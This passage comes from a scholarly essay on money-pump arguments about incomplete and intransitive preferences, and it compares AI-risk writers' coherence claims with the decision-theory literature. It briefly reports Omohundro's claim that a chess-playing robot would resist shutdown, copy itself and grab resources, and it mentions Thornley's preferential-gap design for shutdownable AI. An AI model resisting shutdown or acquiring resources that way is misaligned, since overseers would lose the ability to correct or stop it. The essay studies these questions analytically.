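| L⁻ or C⁻ | either | C⁻ | policy forbids both |

After she gives up law at full pay, two of the four choices are settled. The other two stay open because the policy forbids only contracts worse than L, so she may even swap back to L. Her choices can also still reveal the gap in her preferences, since she may choose L over either C or C⁻, or either of them over L, although she prefers C to C⁻.

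If she then swaps back to law, she will have turned down both full-pay contracts, and the objection becomes much stronger because her choices now fit a complete ranking, with L and C tied at the top and the soured contracts below them. The policy would rule out every option on the last menu, but she has to take one. The natural exception is that the policy lapses in such cases, so she may take either. A chooser with foresight would not get to this point if she could keep a full-pay contract, but a recession that cut everyone's pay could put her there.

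In general, the policy settles a choice between two options she can't rank only if she has turned down something she prefers to one of them. For example, if she had turned down law with an extra $1,000, the policy would stop her from choosing L over C. So it never settles the choice between the best law contract and the best clarinet contract she ever encounters. How much of her ranking it fills in depends on how many good options she has turned down, and filling in the rest might take a very long time.

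What someone may choose also depends on which options she has already given up. Suppose another person with the same preferences has never been offered law at full pay (L). She once gave up the clarinet (C) for soured law (L⁻) and later swapped back. She may still choose either L⁻ or C, whereas our chooser must take C because she gave up L. No single ranking of the four contracts, fixed before either of them started choosing, would predict what both may do.

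Does our chooser now prefer the clarinet to soured law? If preferring C to L⁻ just means reliably choosing C, then she does, and following the policy has given her a new preference. But we usually expect more from a preference. Someone who prefers C to L⁻ should also want a better chance of C when L⁻ is the alternative. Suppose that after giving up law at full pay, our chooser can have one of two lotteries:

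- a 60 per cent chance of soured law and a 40 per cent chance of the clarinet;
- a 40 per cent chance of soured law and a 60 per cent chance of the clarinet.

Anyone who preferred the clarinet to soured law would take the lottery with the better chance of the clarinet, but our chooser may take either lottery. The one that favours soured law scores 7 and 5.8 on her two utility functions, while the contract she gave up scores 10 and 4. She doesn't prefer that contract to the lottery, so the policy allows her to take the lottery.

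This does not let the trader exploit her. She could well end up with a worse version of a job she once had, but she does not disprefer the lottery to anything she was offered. If she had earlier turned down a 60 per cent chance of law at full pay and a 40 per cent chance of the clarinet, she would disprefer the new lottery to that one, and the policy would forbid it.

The example also fits Gustafsson's account, on which a preference is a disposition to rank two options when comparing them. The chooser can refuse soured law because of what she gave up, even if she ranks neither soured law nor the clarinet at least as high as the other when she compares them.

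### Narrowing the options in advance

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formally describes agents that avoid dominated plans without completing their preferences. The paper grew out of a dispute over Elliott Thornley's proposed design for AI systems that would let people shut them down. The design relies on preferential gaps, and Petersen rejects John Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that such gaps make an agent play strictly dominated strategies.

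Petersen's rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. In outline, the agent considers every plan available at the start, rules out any plan if it prefers the result of another, and then takes only steps that continue one of the remaining plans. Petersen also asked how far the rule restricts an agent's later choices, an effect called trammelling in this debate.

When there are no chance events, the restriction is mild. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the chooser can end up with L, C or L⁻, and the rule excludes only L⁻. Maximality would also have excluded L⁻ if she had been offered all three contracts at once. Her refusal of soured law at the second offer is therefore what we would expect from her original preferences, though it may look like a new preference for the clarinet. Likewise, in any finite tree without chance events, she may still aim for any result that she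 could have picked from the full set.

Chance makes a bigger difference. Suppose a fair coin decides which offer the chooser will get. If it lands heads, she can have law at full pay or the clarinet with a pay cut. If it lands tails, she can have law with a pay cut or the clarinet at full pay. Soured clarinet scores 3 and 9 on her two functions, so her four plans have these expected utilities:

| Plan | First function | Second function |
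|---|---|---|
| Law either way | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Clarinet either way | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Full pay either way | 7 | 7 |
| Reduced pay either way | 6 | 6 |

She prefers the plan of taking full pay to that of taking reduced pay. But each step of the worse plan looks permissible when she comes to it, because after heads she has a gap between the clarinet with a pay cut and law at full pay, and after tails she has a gap between law with a pay cut and the clarinet at full pay. Remembering what she has turned down does not help, because she makes only one choice. To avoid the dominated plan, she has to coordinate what she would do after heads with what she would do after tails, although only one will happen.

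(Someone who thinks it permissible to refuse the extra dollar in Hare's puzzle of the two closed boxes will not see a problem here, because after either result of the toss the chooser has no preference between what the two plans give her.)

A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that its proposal "frontloads" the trammelling, so that it all happens at the beginning. The coin example shows what is right about this. Let w again be the weight on the first function. After heads, law at full pay scores higher than the soured clarinet when w is above 5/12. After tails, soured law scores higher than the clarinet when w is above 7/12. So if w is above 7/12, law scores higher after either result, and if w is below 5/12, the clarinet does. If w is in between, the full-pay option scores higher after either result. No value of w makes the reduced-pay option score higher after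 both heads and tails. Each of the three plans she may follow is therefore one that some expected-utility maximiser would follow.

This holds more generally when there are finitely many plans and utility functions and the chooser can randomise between plans. She will then prefer some lottery to any plan that is best on no weighting, just as she prefers a coin toss between law and the clarinet to the compromise job. Any plan she may follow is therefore among the best on some weighting, and anyone who watched her carry it out could describe her as maximising a single utility function. If she cannot randomise, she may also follow some plans that are best on no weighting, such as one that leads to the compromise job.

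But the weighting is part of the plan, and her preferences do not determine it. Before she adopts a plan, we can predict only that she will not choose reduced pay either way. Another person with the same preferences might plan on law whatever happens, while she plans on the clarinet. For Thornley's purposes, it could matter a great deal whether an agent has a fixed ranking from the start or has gaps that it resolves in one of several ways.

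The weighting also doesn't have to last beyond the choices her plan covers. Suppose the coin toss and its offers come up twice, for two successive contracts whose utilities add up. The chooser plans on law either way the first time and on the clarinet either way the second time. Her total is 13 on both functions, whereas full pay both times would have given her 14 on both. If she had known about both tosses from the start, Petersen's rule would have excluded this plan as dominated. If the second toss came as a surprise, she had no such plan to exclude, and nothing in her preferences or earlier plan requires her to use the same weighting again. An agent with complete preferences would, barring ties, treat both tosses the same way. The chooser is free to treat them differently, though she has less of this freedom the further ahead she can see.

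## Transitivity and independence without completeness

If an agent is permitted to have preferential gaps, it may also be exempt from parts of the other axioms, because Gustafsson often assumes Completeness when he argues for them. His money pump against strict cycles does not require that assumption, and neither do several of his other arguments.

### Violating Transitivity without a strict cycle

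Acyclicity forbids strict cycles of any length: if X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then Xₙ ≻ X₁ is false. Transitivity is more demanding. Someone can violate it over three options without any strict cycle, in these ways:

- A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A. An academic prefers a full professorship (A) to an associate one (B), and an associate one to an assistant one (C), but for him the assistant's extra $1,000 exactly makes up for two ranks.
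- A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste prefers three lumps of sugar (A) to one (B), but she cannot tell two lumps (C) from either.
- A ≿ B ≿ C ∥ A. Another academic has the same first two preferences, but he cannot say whether $1,000 makes up for two ranks. His case, A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A, mixes strict preferences with a gap.

The Upfront Money Pump ends with an offer to swap A for C, and none of these people prefers C to A. The coffee drinker, for example, knows that if she refuses to pay, she can end up with three lumps or two. She likes both at least as much as paying for three, so she keeps her money.

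### Breaking ties with a small charge

Souring an option can extend the argument by turning a tie into a strict preference. Suppose the coffee drinker also cares about money and would pay up to ten cents to have three lumps instead of one. A café charges five cents extra for three lumps, two cents extra for two, and nothing for one.

1. She prefers three lumps for five cents to one lump for free, since five cents is less than she would pay.
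2. She prefers one lump for free to two lumps for two cents, since they taste the same to her.
3. She prefers two lumps for two cents to three lumps for five cents, for the same reason.

These preferences form a strict cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump works against her. For the academic with the tie, souring one option is enough to produce a strict cycle. If A⁻ is the full professorship minus $20, he prefers A⁻ to B, B to C, and C to A⁻.

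Both derivations assume that if someone is indifferent between X and Y, she prefers X to a soured version of Y. This is a special case of Transitivity, so a critic could say that the derivations assume what they are supposed to prove. Gustafsson considers someone who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston, whether the Boston trip is free or costs $1, though she prefers the free Boston trip to the $1 one. He replies that this indifference, like a preferential gap, is insensitive to sourings, so a variant of the Precaution Money Pump works against it. This reply is only as strong as his argument for Completeness, since both use the same principle of precaution.

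### Three gambles

Gustafsson published a second extension in 2010, which leaves the ties in place. It puts the options into gambles over three events, exactly one of which will happen. For the coffee drinker, the gambles could be these:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Second | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Third | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

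If event 1 happens, she prefers what the first gamble gives her to what the second gives her. In the other two events, she is indifferent between what they give her. A dominance principle requires her to prefer the first gamble to the second, because it is at least as good for her in every event and better in one that might happen. By the same reasoning, she prefers the second gamble to the third and the third to the first, so the ties among the cups lead to a cycle of strict preferences among the gambles.

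The dominance principle does not directly assume that her preferences among the cups are transitive. But she could reject it here if she cares only about the odds. If the events are equally likely, each gamble gives her a one-in-three chance of each cup, so she might see no reason to prefer one gamble to another. Gustafsson acknowledges that the principle is also close to Independence, which he later uses Transitivity to argue for. He considers the souring approach better in this respect.

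In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) accepts that the argument is valid but thinks it applies to fewer agents than it seems to, because a theorist cannot dictate how likely the agent thinks each event is. If the coffee drinker is certain that event 1 will not happen, she has no reason to prefer the first gamble to the second. Mongin calls the resulting preferences a well-behaved ordering, but they are still intransitive. She is indifferent between the first two gambles, yet she prefers the second to the third and the third to the first. Transitivity fails in the same way for the academic with the tie, and a small charge would turn these preferences into a strict cycle.

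His deeper objection is that preferences can depend on the events themselves. He imagines a rock climber choosing which of three mountains, 4,810, 4,633 and 4,061 metres high, to climb next year. If the climber turns out to be very fit, all three will bore him equally, and if he is in poor shape, all three will be equally horrendous. He will prefer one to another only if he is moderately fit and their heights differ enough. If the three events are his possible levels of fitness, the gambles produce only one strict preference, which is not enough for a cycle.

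We could use the colours on a roulette wheel as the events instead. Mongin replies that each colour would still leave the climber's fitness uncertain, so the climber would have no definite preference given a colour. This does not seem to follow if, as Mongin suggests, the climber's original preferences already average over how fit he might be. He learns nothing about his fitness from the colour, so he should have the same averaged preferences whatever the colour. Mongin's objection is stronger when the agent cares about the colours or does not believe the wheel is random.

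### When the last link is a gap

Neither extension works on the academic who cannot compare C with A. A small charge does not give him a preference between them, and the dominance principle does not apply because he would have to compare them in one of the three events. Gustafsson therefore rules out this case by appealing to Completeness.

The earlier paper *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) argues that the money-pump argument for Transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate, so that there is no fact about which complete ranking the agent has. One way to see the difference is to suppose that someone's preferences definitely violate Transitivity. If they are indeterminate, they violate it on every way of settling them, and each way gives a complete ranking to which a money pump applies.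 If they contain a real gap, there is no such ranking. In the Upfront Money Pump, the academic may then keep A at the last offer, and nothing requires him to pay at the first.

A commenter in an online discussion proposed a different pump for this case. The academic first chooses between A and C. If he takes C, a trader offers him B for a cent, and then A for another cent. A myopic academic might take C, since he does not prefer A to C, and then pay for both upgrades. He would end up with A minus two cents, when he could have taken A at the start.

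If he foresees the offers, he knows that he would accept the last one. Once he has C, he is therefore choosing between keeping it and ending up with A less two cents, and he has a gap between those. So taking C at the start could leave him with a soured version of A, but not with anything he prefers to A. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, the principle that Gustafsson uses against incomplete preferences, requires him to take A at once, and he pays nothing. Even without that principle, nothing requires him to take C or to pay.

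It may still be possible to pump the academic with the tie, and Gustafsson uses the following offers against him. He starts with A, and the sequence ends when he accepts an offer. C⁺ is the assistant professorship with a bonus small enough that he still prefers B to it.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | pays $20 and keeps A (A⁻) | hears the second offer |
| Second | swaps A for B | hears the third offer |
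| Third | swaps A for C⁺ | hears the fourth offer |
| Fourth | swaps A for C | keeps A |

These offers also work against the academic with the gap, provided that we accept precaution:

1. At the fourth offer he may choose C or A.
2. At the third, refusing C⁺ could therefore lead to C, which is a soured version of it, and he does not prefer A to C. Precaution requires him to take C⁺.
3. At the second, he prefers B to C⁺, so he takes B.
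4. At the first, he prefers A⁻ to B, so he pays $20 to keep the contract he had.

This pump does not assume Completeness, or that his gap survives sourings on both sides. But it relies on precaution, which an agent that keeps to its plans can resist. If the academic plans to refuse everything, he never has to turn down something he strictly prefers to A. (He cannot prefer C⁺ to A, because that would complete a strict cycle.)

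The policy of never taking anything worse than a rejected option can be harder to follow for an agent whose strict preferences are not transitive. Suppose he prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C, and he can either take A or move on to a choice between B and C. If he turns down A, the policy forbids him to take B, so he must take C, although he prefers B to C. The earlier guarantee against such conflicts assumed that strict preferences are transitive.

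### What survives without Completeness

Gustafsson also argues for Strong Acyclicity, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains at least one strict preference. It rules out the preferences of the academic with the tie and of the coffee drinker, but not those of the academic with the gap. His argument does not assume Completeness and uses either repeated sourings or a longer version of the three gambles.

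Strong Acyclicity is weaker than Transitivity. The economist Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that preferences satisfy it exactly when one could extend them to a complete and transitive ranking without reversing any strict preference or breaking any tie. The academic with the gap could complete his preferences by deciding that he prefers A to C. So if we accept the argument for Strong Acyclicity but not the one for Completeness, rational preferences must be completable, but they need not be complete or even transitive.

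The table shows which of Gustafsson's arguments use Completeness.

| Requirement | Does the argument assume Completeness? | Other requirements it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity | No | None |
| Strong Acyclicity | No | None |
| Weakest version of Independence | No | None |
| Independence for Constant Outcomes | No | None |
| Transitivity of strict preference | Yes | Acyclicity |
| Transitivity | Yes | None |
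| Stronger versions of Independence | Yes | Transitivity |
| Continuity | Yes | Transitivity and Independence |

The weakest version of Independence forbids only reversals. If an agent prefers X to Y, it must not prefer YpZ to XpZ, where XpZ is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. For example, an agent that prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million must not reverse that preference when both options carry the same added chance of paying nothing.

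Suppose that he starts with a one-in-three chance of $3 million, decided in two stages. He has a two-in-three chance of passing the first stage, which gives him an even chance of $3 million in the second. Otherwise he gets nothing. A trader offers to leave him alone for $20, payable whatever happens. If he refuses and passes the first stage, the trader will offer him $1 million for his even chance, and he knows that he would accept. Refusing to pay therefore gives him a two-in-three chance of $1 million. He prefers his original gamble to that even after paying $20, so he pays, although he could have kept the gamble for free by refusing both offers. Each step follows from a strict preference, so gaps elsewhere in his preferences would not protect him.

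Independence for Constant Outcomes covers a better-known example by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Against these preferences, Gustafsson uses a coin toss that gives the agent the less preferred lottery from one pair or the other:

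- Heads gives her an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. She would then pay, say, $2 to swap it for the 10 per cent chance of $5 million.
- Tails gives her the three-prize lottery. She would then pay $2 to swap it for $1 million for certain.

With or without these swaps, her overall odds before the toss are a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. She can foresee paying $2 for the same odds, so she would rather pay $1 at the start to avoid the swaps, even though she could have kept the original gamble for free.

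The four axioms require a stronger version of Independence, on which an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in its place. An agent can violate this without reversing its preference, either by being indifferent between the two gambles or by having a preferential gap, where it cannot rank them. Gustafsson turns indifference into a reversed preference by making X slightly worse, which requires Transitivity and a dominance principle. He can rule out the gap only by assuming Completeness. Mira, who cannot rank certain trades between marbles and matchsticks, could therefore resist the argument that she must prefer the Hard Game by having a gap at one of its steps. The money pumps that do not assume Completeness would not count against her for that.

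The near-money-pump for Continuity applies to someone who prefers two candy bars to one but would accept no risk of death for the second bar. If she has two bars and a tiny risk of death, she will pay a fixed sum to remove the risk, however small it is. She would almost certainly have survived without paying, so her loss is almost certain rather than sure. An agent that first minimises the chance of the worst outcome, then that of the next worst, and so on, satisfies the other three axioms, and no pump gives it a sure loss. The argument uses Completeness to rule out someone who has a gap, instead of a tie, between one bar and some gamble on two bars and death.

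### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond developed another argument in 1988, which involves no exploiter. It derives a complete ordering and Independence from assumptions about how an agent behaves in decision trees:

- At every choice node in every finite tree, the agent may choose at least one option.
- Which results the agent may reach depends only on which results the tree makes available, and not on the tree's shape. Hammond called this consequentialism.
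- What the agent may choose at a node is the same whether the node belongs to a larger tree or is the start of a tree of its own.

Suppose an agent can take one of several results now or move on to a node with a smaller menu. By consequentialism, the results it may reach are exactly those it may choose from the full menu, which contains the results from both options. By the last assumption, if it moves on, it may choose exactly what it may choose from the smaller menu alone. So if at least one result on the smaller menu is permissible in the full menu, then any result on the smaller menu is permissible there exactly when it is permissible in the full menu.

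Let X ≿ Y mean that the agent may choose X when only X and Y are available. This relation is complete, because the agent may choose something from every pair. It is also transitive. Suppose that X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, and consider the menu of all three. If Z is permissible there, Y must be too, because the agent may choose Y over Z. If Y is permissible, X must be too, for the same reason. So X is permissible whichever option we start with, and it remains permissible when only X and Z are available, which means that X ≿ Z.

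For Independence, suppose that the agent faces a choice between X and Y with probability p, and otherwise gets Z. If it reaches the choice, it must choose between X and Y as it would if there had been no chance event. Its plans in this tree lead to the lotteries XpZ and YpZ, so it may choose X over Y exactly when it may choose XpZ over YpZ. Hammond then added a continuity assumption to derive expected utility.

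If the chooser who cannot rank law and the clarinet follows maximality, she cannot satisfy all of these assumptions. She may choose soured law (L⁻) when the clarinet (C) is the only alternative, but not when law at full pay (L) is also available. The conflict arises in a tree where she gives up L to reach the choice between C and L⁻. If she may then take L⁻, the results she may reach depend on the shape of the tree. If she must refuse it because she once had L, she treats the later choice differently from the same choice on its own.

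An agent that keeps to its plans does the latter, so it can satisfy consequentialism while rejecting Hammond's last assumption. The completeness he derives also concerns permissible choice, and people who believe in gaps need not deny it. But his assumptions also require a permission to choose either option to behave like indifference, and they dispute that requirement.

Gustafsson notes that his Principle of Unexploitability is weaker than Hammond's consequentialism, because it forbids only paying for what one could have kept for free. He also answers an objection by the philosopher Johanna Thoma. She argues that backward induction makes sense if an agent aims at each moment to get what it most prefers then, and that consequentialism about plans makes sense if it aims to do well by its preferences over the results available at the start. Neither aim supports both principles, and an agent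 that violates Independence cannot always satisfy both aims. Gustafsson replies that this conflict is a sign that the preferences are irrational, since an expected-utility maximiser never faces it. But gaps in an agent's preferences do not force the conflict on their own, since our chooser in the tree above can satisfy both aims by keeping law, or by taking the clarinet and refusing soured law.

### Giving up Independence or giving up the ordering

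Also in 1988, Teddy Seidenfeld argued that giving up Independence while keeping a complete ordering leads to incoherence in sequential choice, whereas giving up the ordering while keeping Independence need not.

His test is whether an agent's present choice changes when we replace an option at a later decision with one the agent would find exactly as good. Suppose the man who prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million is indifferent between that even chance and $900,000 for sure. He can have either a two-in-three chance of $1 million or a two-in-three chance of reaching a later decision where the best available option is an even chance of $3 million. He chooses the second, because it amounts to a one-in-three chance of $3 million.

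If $900,000 replaces that even chance, he would be just as happy with it when he reached the later decision. But today he is choosing between a two-in-three chance of $1 million and a two-in-three chance of $900,000, so he switches to the chance of $1 million. His choice today therefore depends on a difference he would not care about at the later decision.

Isaac Levi's theory, which uses E-admissibility, gives up the ordering but passes this test. If an agent with several utility functions is indifferent between two prospects, every function assigns them the same utility, so replacing one with the other in a larger plan changes nothing. The test does not apply to replacing law with the clarinet, because our chooser is not indifferent between them.

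Passing the test is not enough to avoid dominated plans. If a coin toss decides which careers come with a pay cut, and our chooser judges each choice separately, she can still end up with reduced pay whichever way the coin lands. In his reply to Seidenfeld, Hammond defended the ordering as well as Independence, since his assumptions about decision trees imply both. Edward McClennen instead replied that an agent could violate Independence and still avoid dominated plans by being resolute, so he denied that it must treat a later decision as if it stood alone.

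One could also object that Seidenfeld's test assumes what it is supposed to prove, since someone who rejects Independence has no obvious reason to accept that equally good options are interchangeable within a larger plan. Seidenfeld offered a separate proof that they are. Wlodek Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that the proof was invalid, and the two were still debating a revised version in 2000. Their dispute does not affect the pump against the man with the reversed preferences, because that pump never replaces one option with another. It needs only his strict preferences, his foresight and the assumption that he will not stick to a plan he would rather abandon.

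## Forum claims about coherent AI agents compared with the literature

From 2007, writers on AI risk used money pumps to argue about how capable machines will behave. They made their case mostly in talks, conference papers and forum posts, and rarely cited the decision theorists who had studied the same arguments. Some of their claims match the theorists' findings, but others rely on steps the theorists had already qualified or rejected.

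### What the AI writers claimed

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked whether anyone could predict the behaviour of a system that had rewritten itself many times. He answered that self-improvement pushes every such system towards one architecture, which he traced to von Neumann's work in economics. In a shorter paper (Omohundro, 2008), he argued that unless its designers are very careful, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

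He explained how self-improvement leads to expected utility maximisation in a talk from March 2008, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). According to what he called the expected utility theorem, an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or others can exploit it. He defined exploitation as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the system's own values. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles. He argued that business rivals and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas a machine that examines its own design would look for every possible weakness and remove those it could fix without using too many resources.

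The traveller is a good example because he wastes his own time and petrol without anyone designing a scheme against him. Backward induction also does not obviously help him. The academic escaped the dean's first scheme by reasoning back from the last offer, but if the roads stay open, the traveller has no last decision to start from.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, gave a much fuller version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He wrote the essay for readers who wonder why anyone should expect an advanced AI to use probabilities and utilities. He begins with someone whose preferences among pizza toppings form a cycle and who pays a penny to end up with the slice he started with. He then turns to Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. If Robert buys a $1 million liver transplant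 that saves one child and passes up a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives with less money. If no rearrangement of the budget would save more lives, his decisions fit a single price per life. For example, he might buy everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more.

Yudkowsky extends this to Robert, an administrator who cares separately about children and old people. Either Robert's spending fits some rate of exchange between the two groups, or he could save more people in one group without losing any in the other. This argument is stronger than the pizza example because it derives the rate from the requirement that Robert waste nothing, rather than assuming he can already say how many old people are worth one child. Yudkowsky cautions that Robert need not have the rate in mind, and that it may fit only roughly when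 the options are large and indivisible. In a footnote, he says his demonstrations are informal arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) questioned the conclusion that an agent must maximize a utility function to avoid being money-pumped. He considered an agent that has either a mushroom or an anchovy pizza and refuses to trade it for the other. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, yet it cannot be money-pumped. Wentworth proposed modeling it as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, that makes a trade only when every member agrees.

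The table compares the claims in these texts, and in the discussions around them, with earlier work.

| Claim | Earlier work that bears on it | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly cyclic preferences expose an agent to losses | Davidson and colleagues; Rabinowicz | 1955; 2000 | Supported, though the simplest pump fails against foresight |
| Theorems show that any agent other than an expected-utility maximiser will follow dominated plans | Von Neumann and Morgenstern; Hammond | 1944; 1988 | False of the theorems that AI writers cited |
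| Ruling out cycles establishes all the axioms | Aumann; Suzumura | 1962; 1976 | False |
| An agent accepts each trade it prefers, one at a time | Pollak; Schick | 1968; 1986 | True only of myopic agents |
| Completeness can be taken for granted | Aumann | 1962 | Decision theorists disagree |
| An agent with unranked options is a committee that trades only by unanimous consent | Bewley; Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok; Mandler | 1986; 2004; 2005 | Partly right, but unanimity is one rule among several |

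### What the cited theorems assume

Omohundro attributed his claim about exploitation to von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, which contains nothing about exploitation. Even his critics sometimes accepted the attribution. For example, *AI prediction case study 5* doubts that an AI would be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser, since real agents can only approximate one, but it still credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with proving that agents using any other decision process can be exploited.

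Other writers relied on different theorems. A reviewer commenting under *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that Yudkowsky never mentions von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, and doubts that this result should count as a coherence theorem. In the AI literature, "coherence theorem" has referred to at least the following results.

| Result | What it shows | What it assumes or leaves out |
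|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when they have an expected-utility representation | Completeness is one of the axioms; no mention of losses |
| Savage | The same kind of result, with the agent's probabilities inferred from its preferences | Any two acts must be comparable; no mention of losses |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | The same kind of result for preferences among propositions | A complete ranking; no mention of losses |
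| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can accept bets that together guarantee a loss | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | No mention of preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | A complete and transitive ranking of results |

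Dutch books do involve sure losses. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. She is offered 0.8 of an apple if it lands heads and 0.8 of an apple if it lands tails, in return for a whole apple. She values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. But this argument applies only to someone who already multiplies her utilities by weights like these.

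The usual Dutch book argument also assumes that the agent will buy and sell a bet at the same price. This assumption excludes agents with imprecise probabilities, like the one in Elga's example. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection, asking what sort of bookmaker would trade like that, and presents Dutch books as shorthand for a longer argument.

Yudkowsky points to the complete class theorem for that longer argument. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theorem in the 1940s. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration, but a small example illustrates the idea. A farmer has to choose a crop before she knows whether the year will be wet or dry.

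| Crop | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Barley | 10 | 4 |
| Millet | 4 | 10 |
| Beans | 6 | 6 |

If she tosses a coin between barley and millet, she can expect 7 in either kind of year, so the coin toss beats beans whatever the weather. Nothing beats barley or millet in this way. Barley is the best choice if the probability of a wet year is above one half, and millet is best if it is below. To prove that every undominated policy is best for some probabilities, we treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the different states of the world. A flat surface then separates an undominated policy from all the points that would dominate it, and the tilt of the surface gives the probabilities.

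The proof needs one number for each crop in each kind of year. A farmer who cannot rank a good barley harvest against a good millet harvest has no such numbers, so the theorem does not apply to her and therefore cannot show that she ought to have complete preferences.

It can be extended to cover her if a set of utility functions represents her preferences. The farmer's table uses the same numbers as the choice between law, the clarinet and the compromise job, with two kinds of weather in place of two utility functions. We can combine states and utility functions by giving each pair its own coordinate. If there are finitely many of each and the chooser can randomise, the same geometry shows that any undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of these coordinates. An observer could therefore describe the policy as maximising a single utility function, although the weight on each of her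 original functions might differ between wet years and dry ones.

This extension is the best support for Yudkowsky's argument about Robert, but it also shows the argument's limit. Suppose Robert saves one child instead of four old people on Monday, and three old people instead of one child on Tuesday. Each decision on its own fits some rate of exchange. Together they save one child and three old people, while the opposite choices would have saved one child and four old people. As with our chooser's two coin tosses, the demand to waste nothing requires one rate for both days only if Robert could plan them together.

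Hammond's 1988 theorem about decision trees comes closer to what the AI writers wanted. But its assumptions do not include a ban on dominated plans, and an agent that sticks to a good plan can violate one of those assumptions without following a dominated plan.

### From cycles to the axioms

Omohundro called a circular preference the simplest kind of vulnerability, and Yudkowsky also began with one. Their view was common among decision theorists, few of whom regard strict cycles as harmless.

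Yudkowsky notes that three toppings have six possible consistent orderings, and in a footnote that there are more if someone can be exactly indifferent between two of them. With ties there are 13. If we also allow preferential gaps, and require only that weak preference be transitive, there are 29. None of the 29 contains a strict cycle, and 16 of them are incomplete. The case against cycles therefore does not show that a rational eater has one of the 13 complete orderings.

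One commenter on this debate tried to supply the missing theorem. The proof assumes that, for any two worlds, the agent has a single sum of money that it would pay to move from the first to the second, or would demand if the sum is negative. Suppose it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to a third. If it would also pay to move from the third back to the first, or would do so for free, a trader could repeat the cycle and collect money each time. So an agent that nobody can pump in this way must demand payment for the last move. The proof is correct, but the commenter acknowledged that assuming a definite price for every move builds in Completeness.

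A less visible use of Completeness appears in Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, a forum post that treats the axioms one by one. Stuart Armstrong wanted to show that a violation of Independence allows a trader to profit from an agent, and he replaced the axiom with one that suited his proof. If X, Y, V and W are prospects, his version requires that

if XpV ≻ YpW, then X ≻ Y or V ≻ W.

Armstrong showed that, given the other axioms, ordinary Independence is equivalent to requiring that an agent that prefers one gamble to another also prefer what the first gamble gives it in at least one of the two possible cases. One direction of the equivalence uses Completeness, because it relies on the fact that preferences satisfying all the axioms have an expected-utility representation.

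Without Completeness, a chooser can satisfy Independence but violate Armstrong's version of it. Ours did so when a coin toss decided which career came with a pay cut. She preferred full pay either way to reduced pay either way, but she had a preferential gap between the two contracts on offer after heads, and another between the two on offer after tails.

To money-pump her, he would first charge her to trade the reduced-pay gamble for the full-pay one, and she would gladly pay. After the coin landed, he would offer to swap back. She has no preference about that swap, so she may refuse it and keep what she paid for. The pump is therefore non-forcing, and the proof gives her no reason to change her preferences.

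Armstrong stated the Completeness assumption at the beginning, explained it as the ability to decide between options, and limited his results to agents that satisfy it. He was less careful in the summary at the top of his post, where he told readers that they are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they deviate from the axioms. Readers could easily take this to cover every deviation.

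### One trade at a time

Yudkowsky's argument for Independence uses a switch with two settings. Setting A gives the player $1 million for certain, and setting B gives him a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The switch starts on A, and a coin toss will decide whether he plays. If the coin lands heads, he gets nothing. Like many of the people Allais had in mind, the player prefers certainty once he is sure to play, but prefers the larger prize while his chances of winning are only about even. So he pays a penny before the toss to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, he pays another penny to move it back to A.

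A player with foresight would not pay the first penny, because he knows that after tails he would return the switch to A, and the penny would have bought him nothing. Schick had made this reply in 1986.

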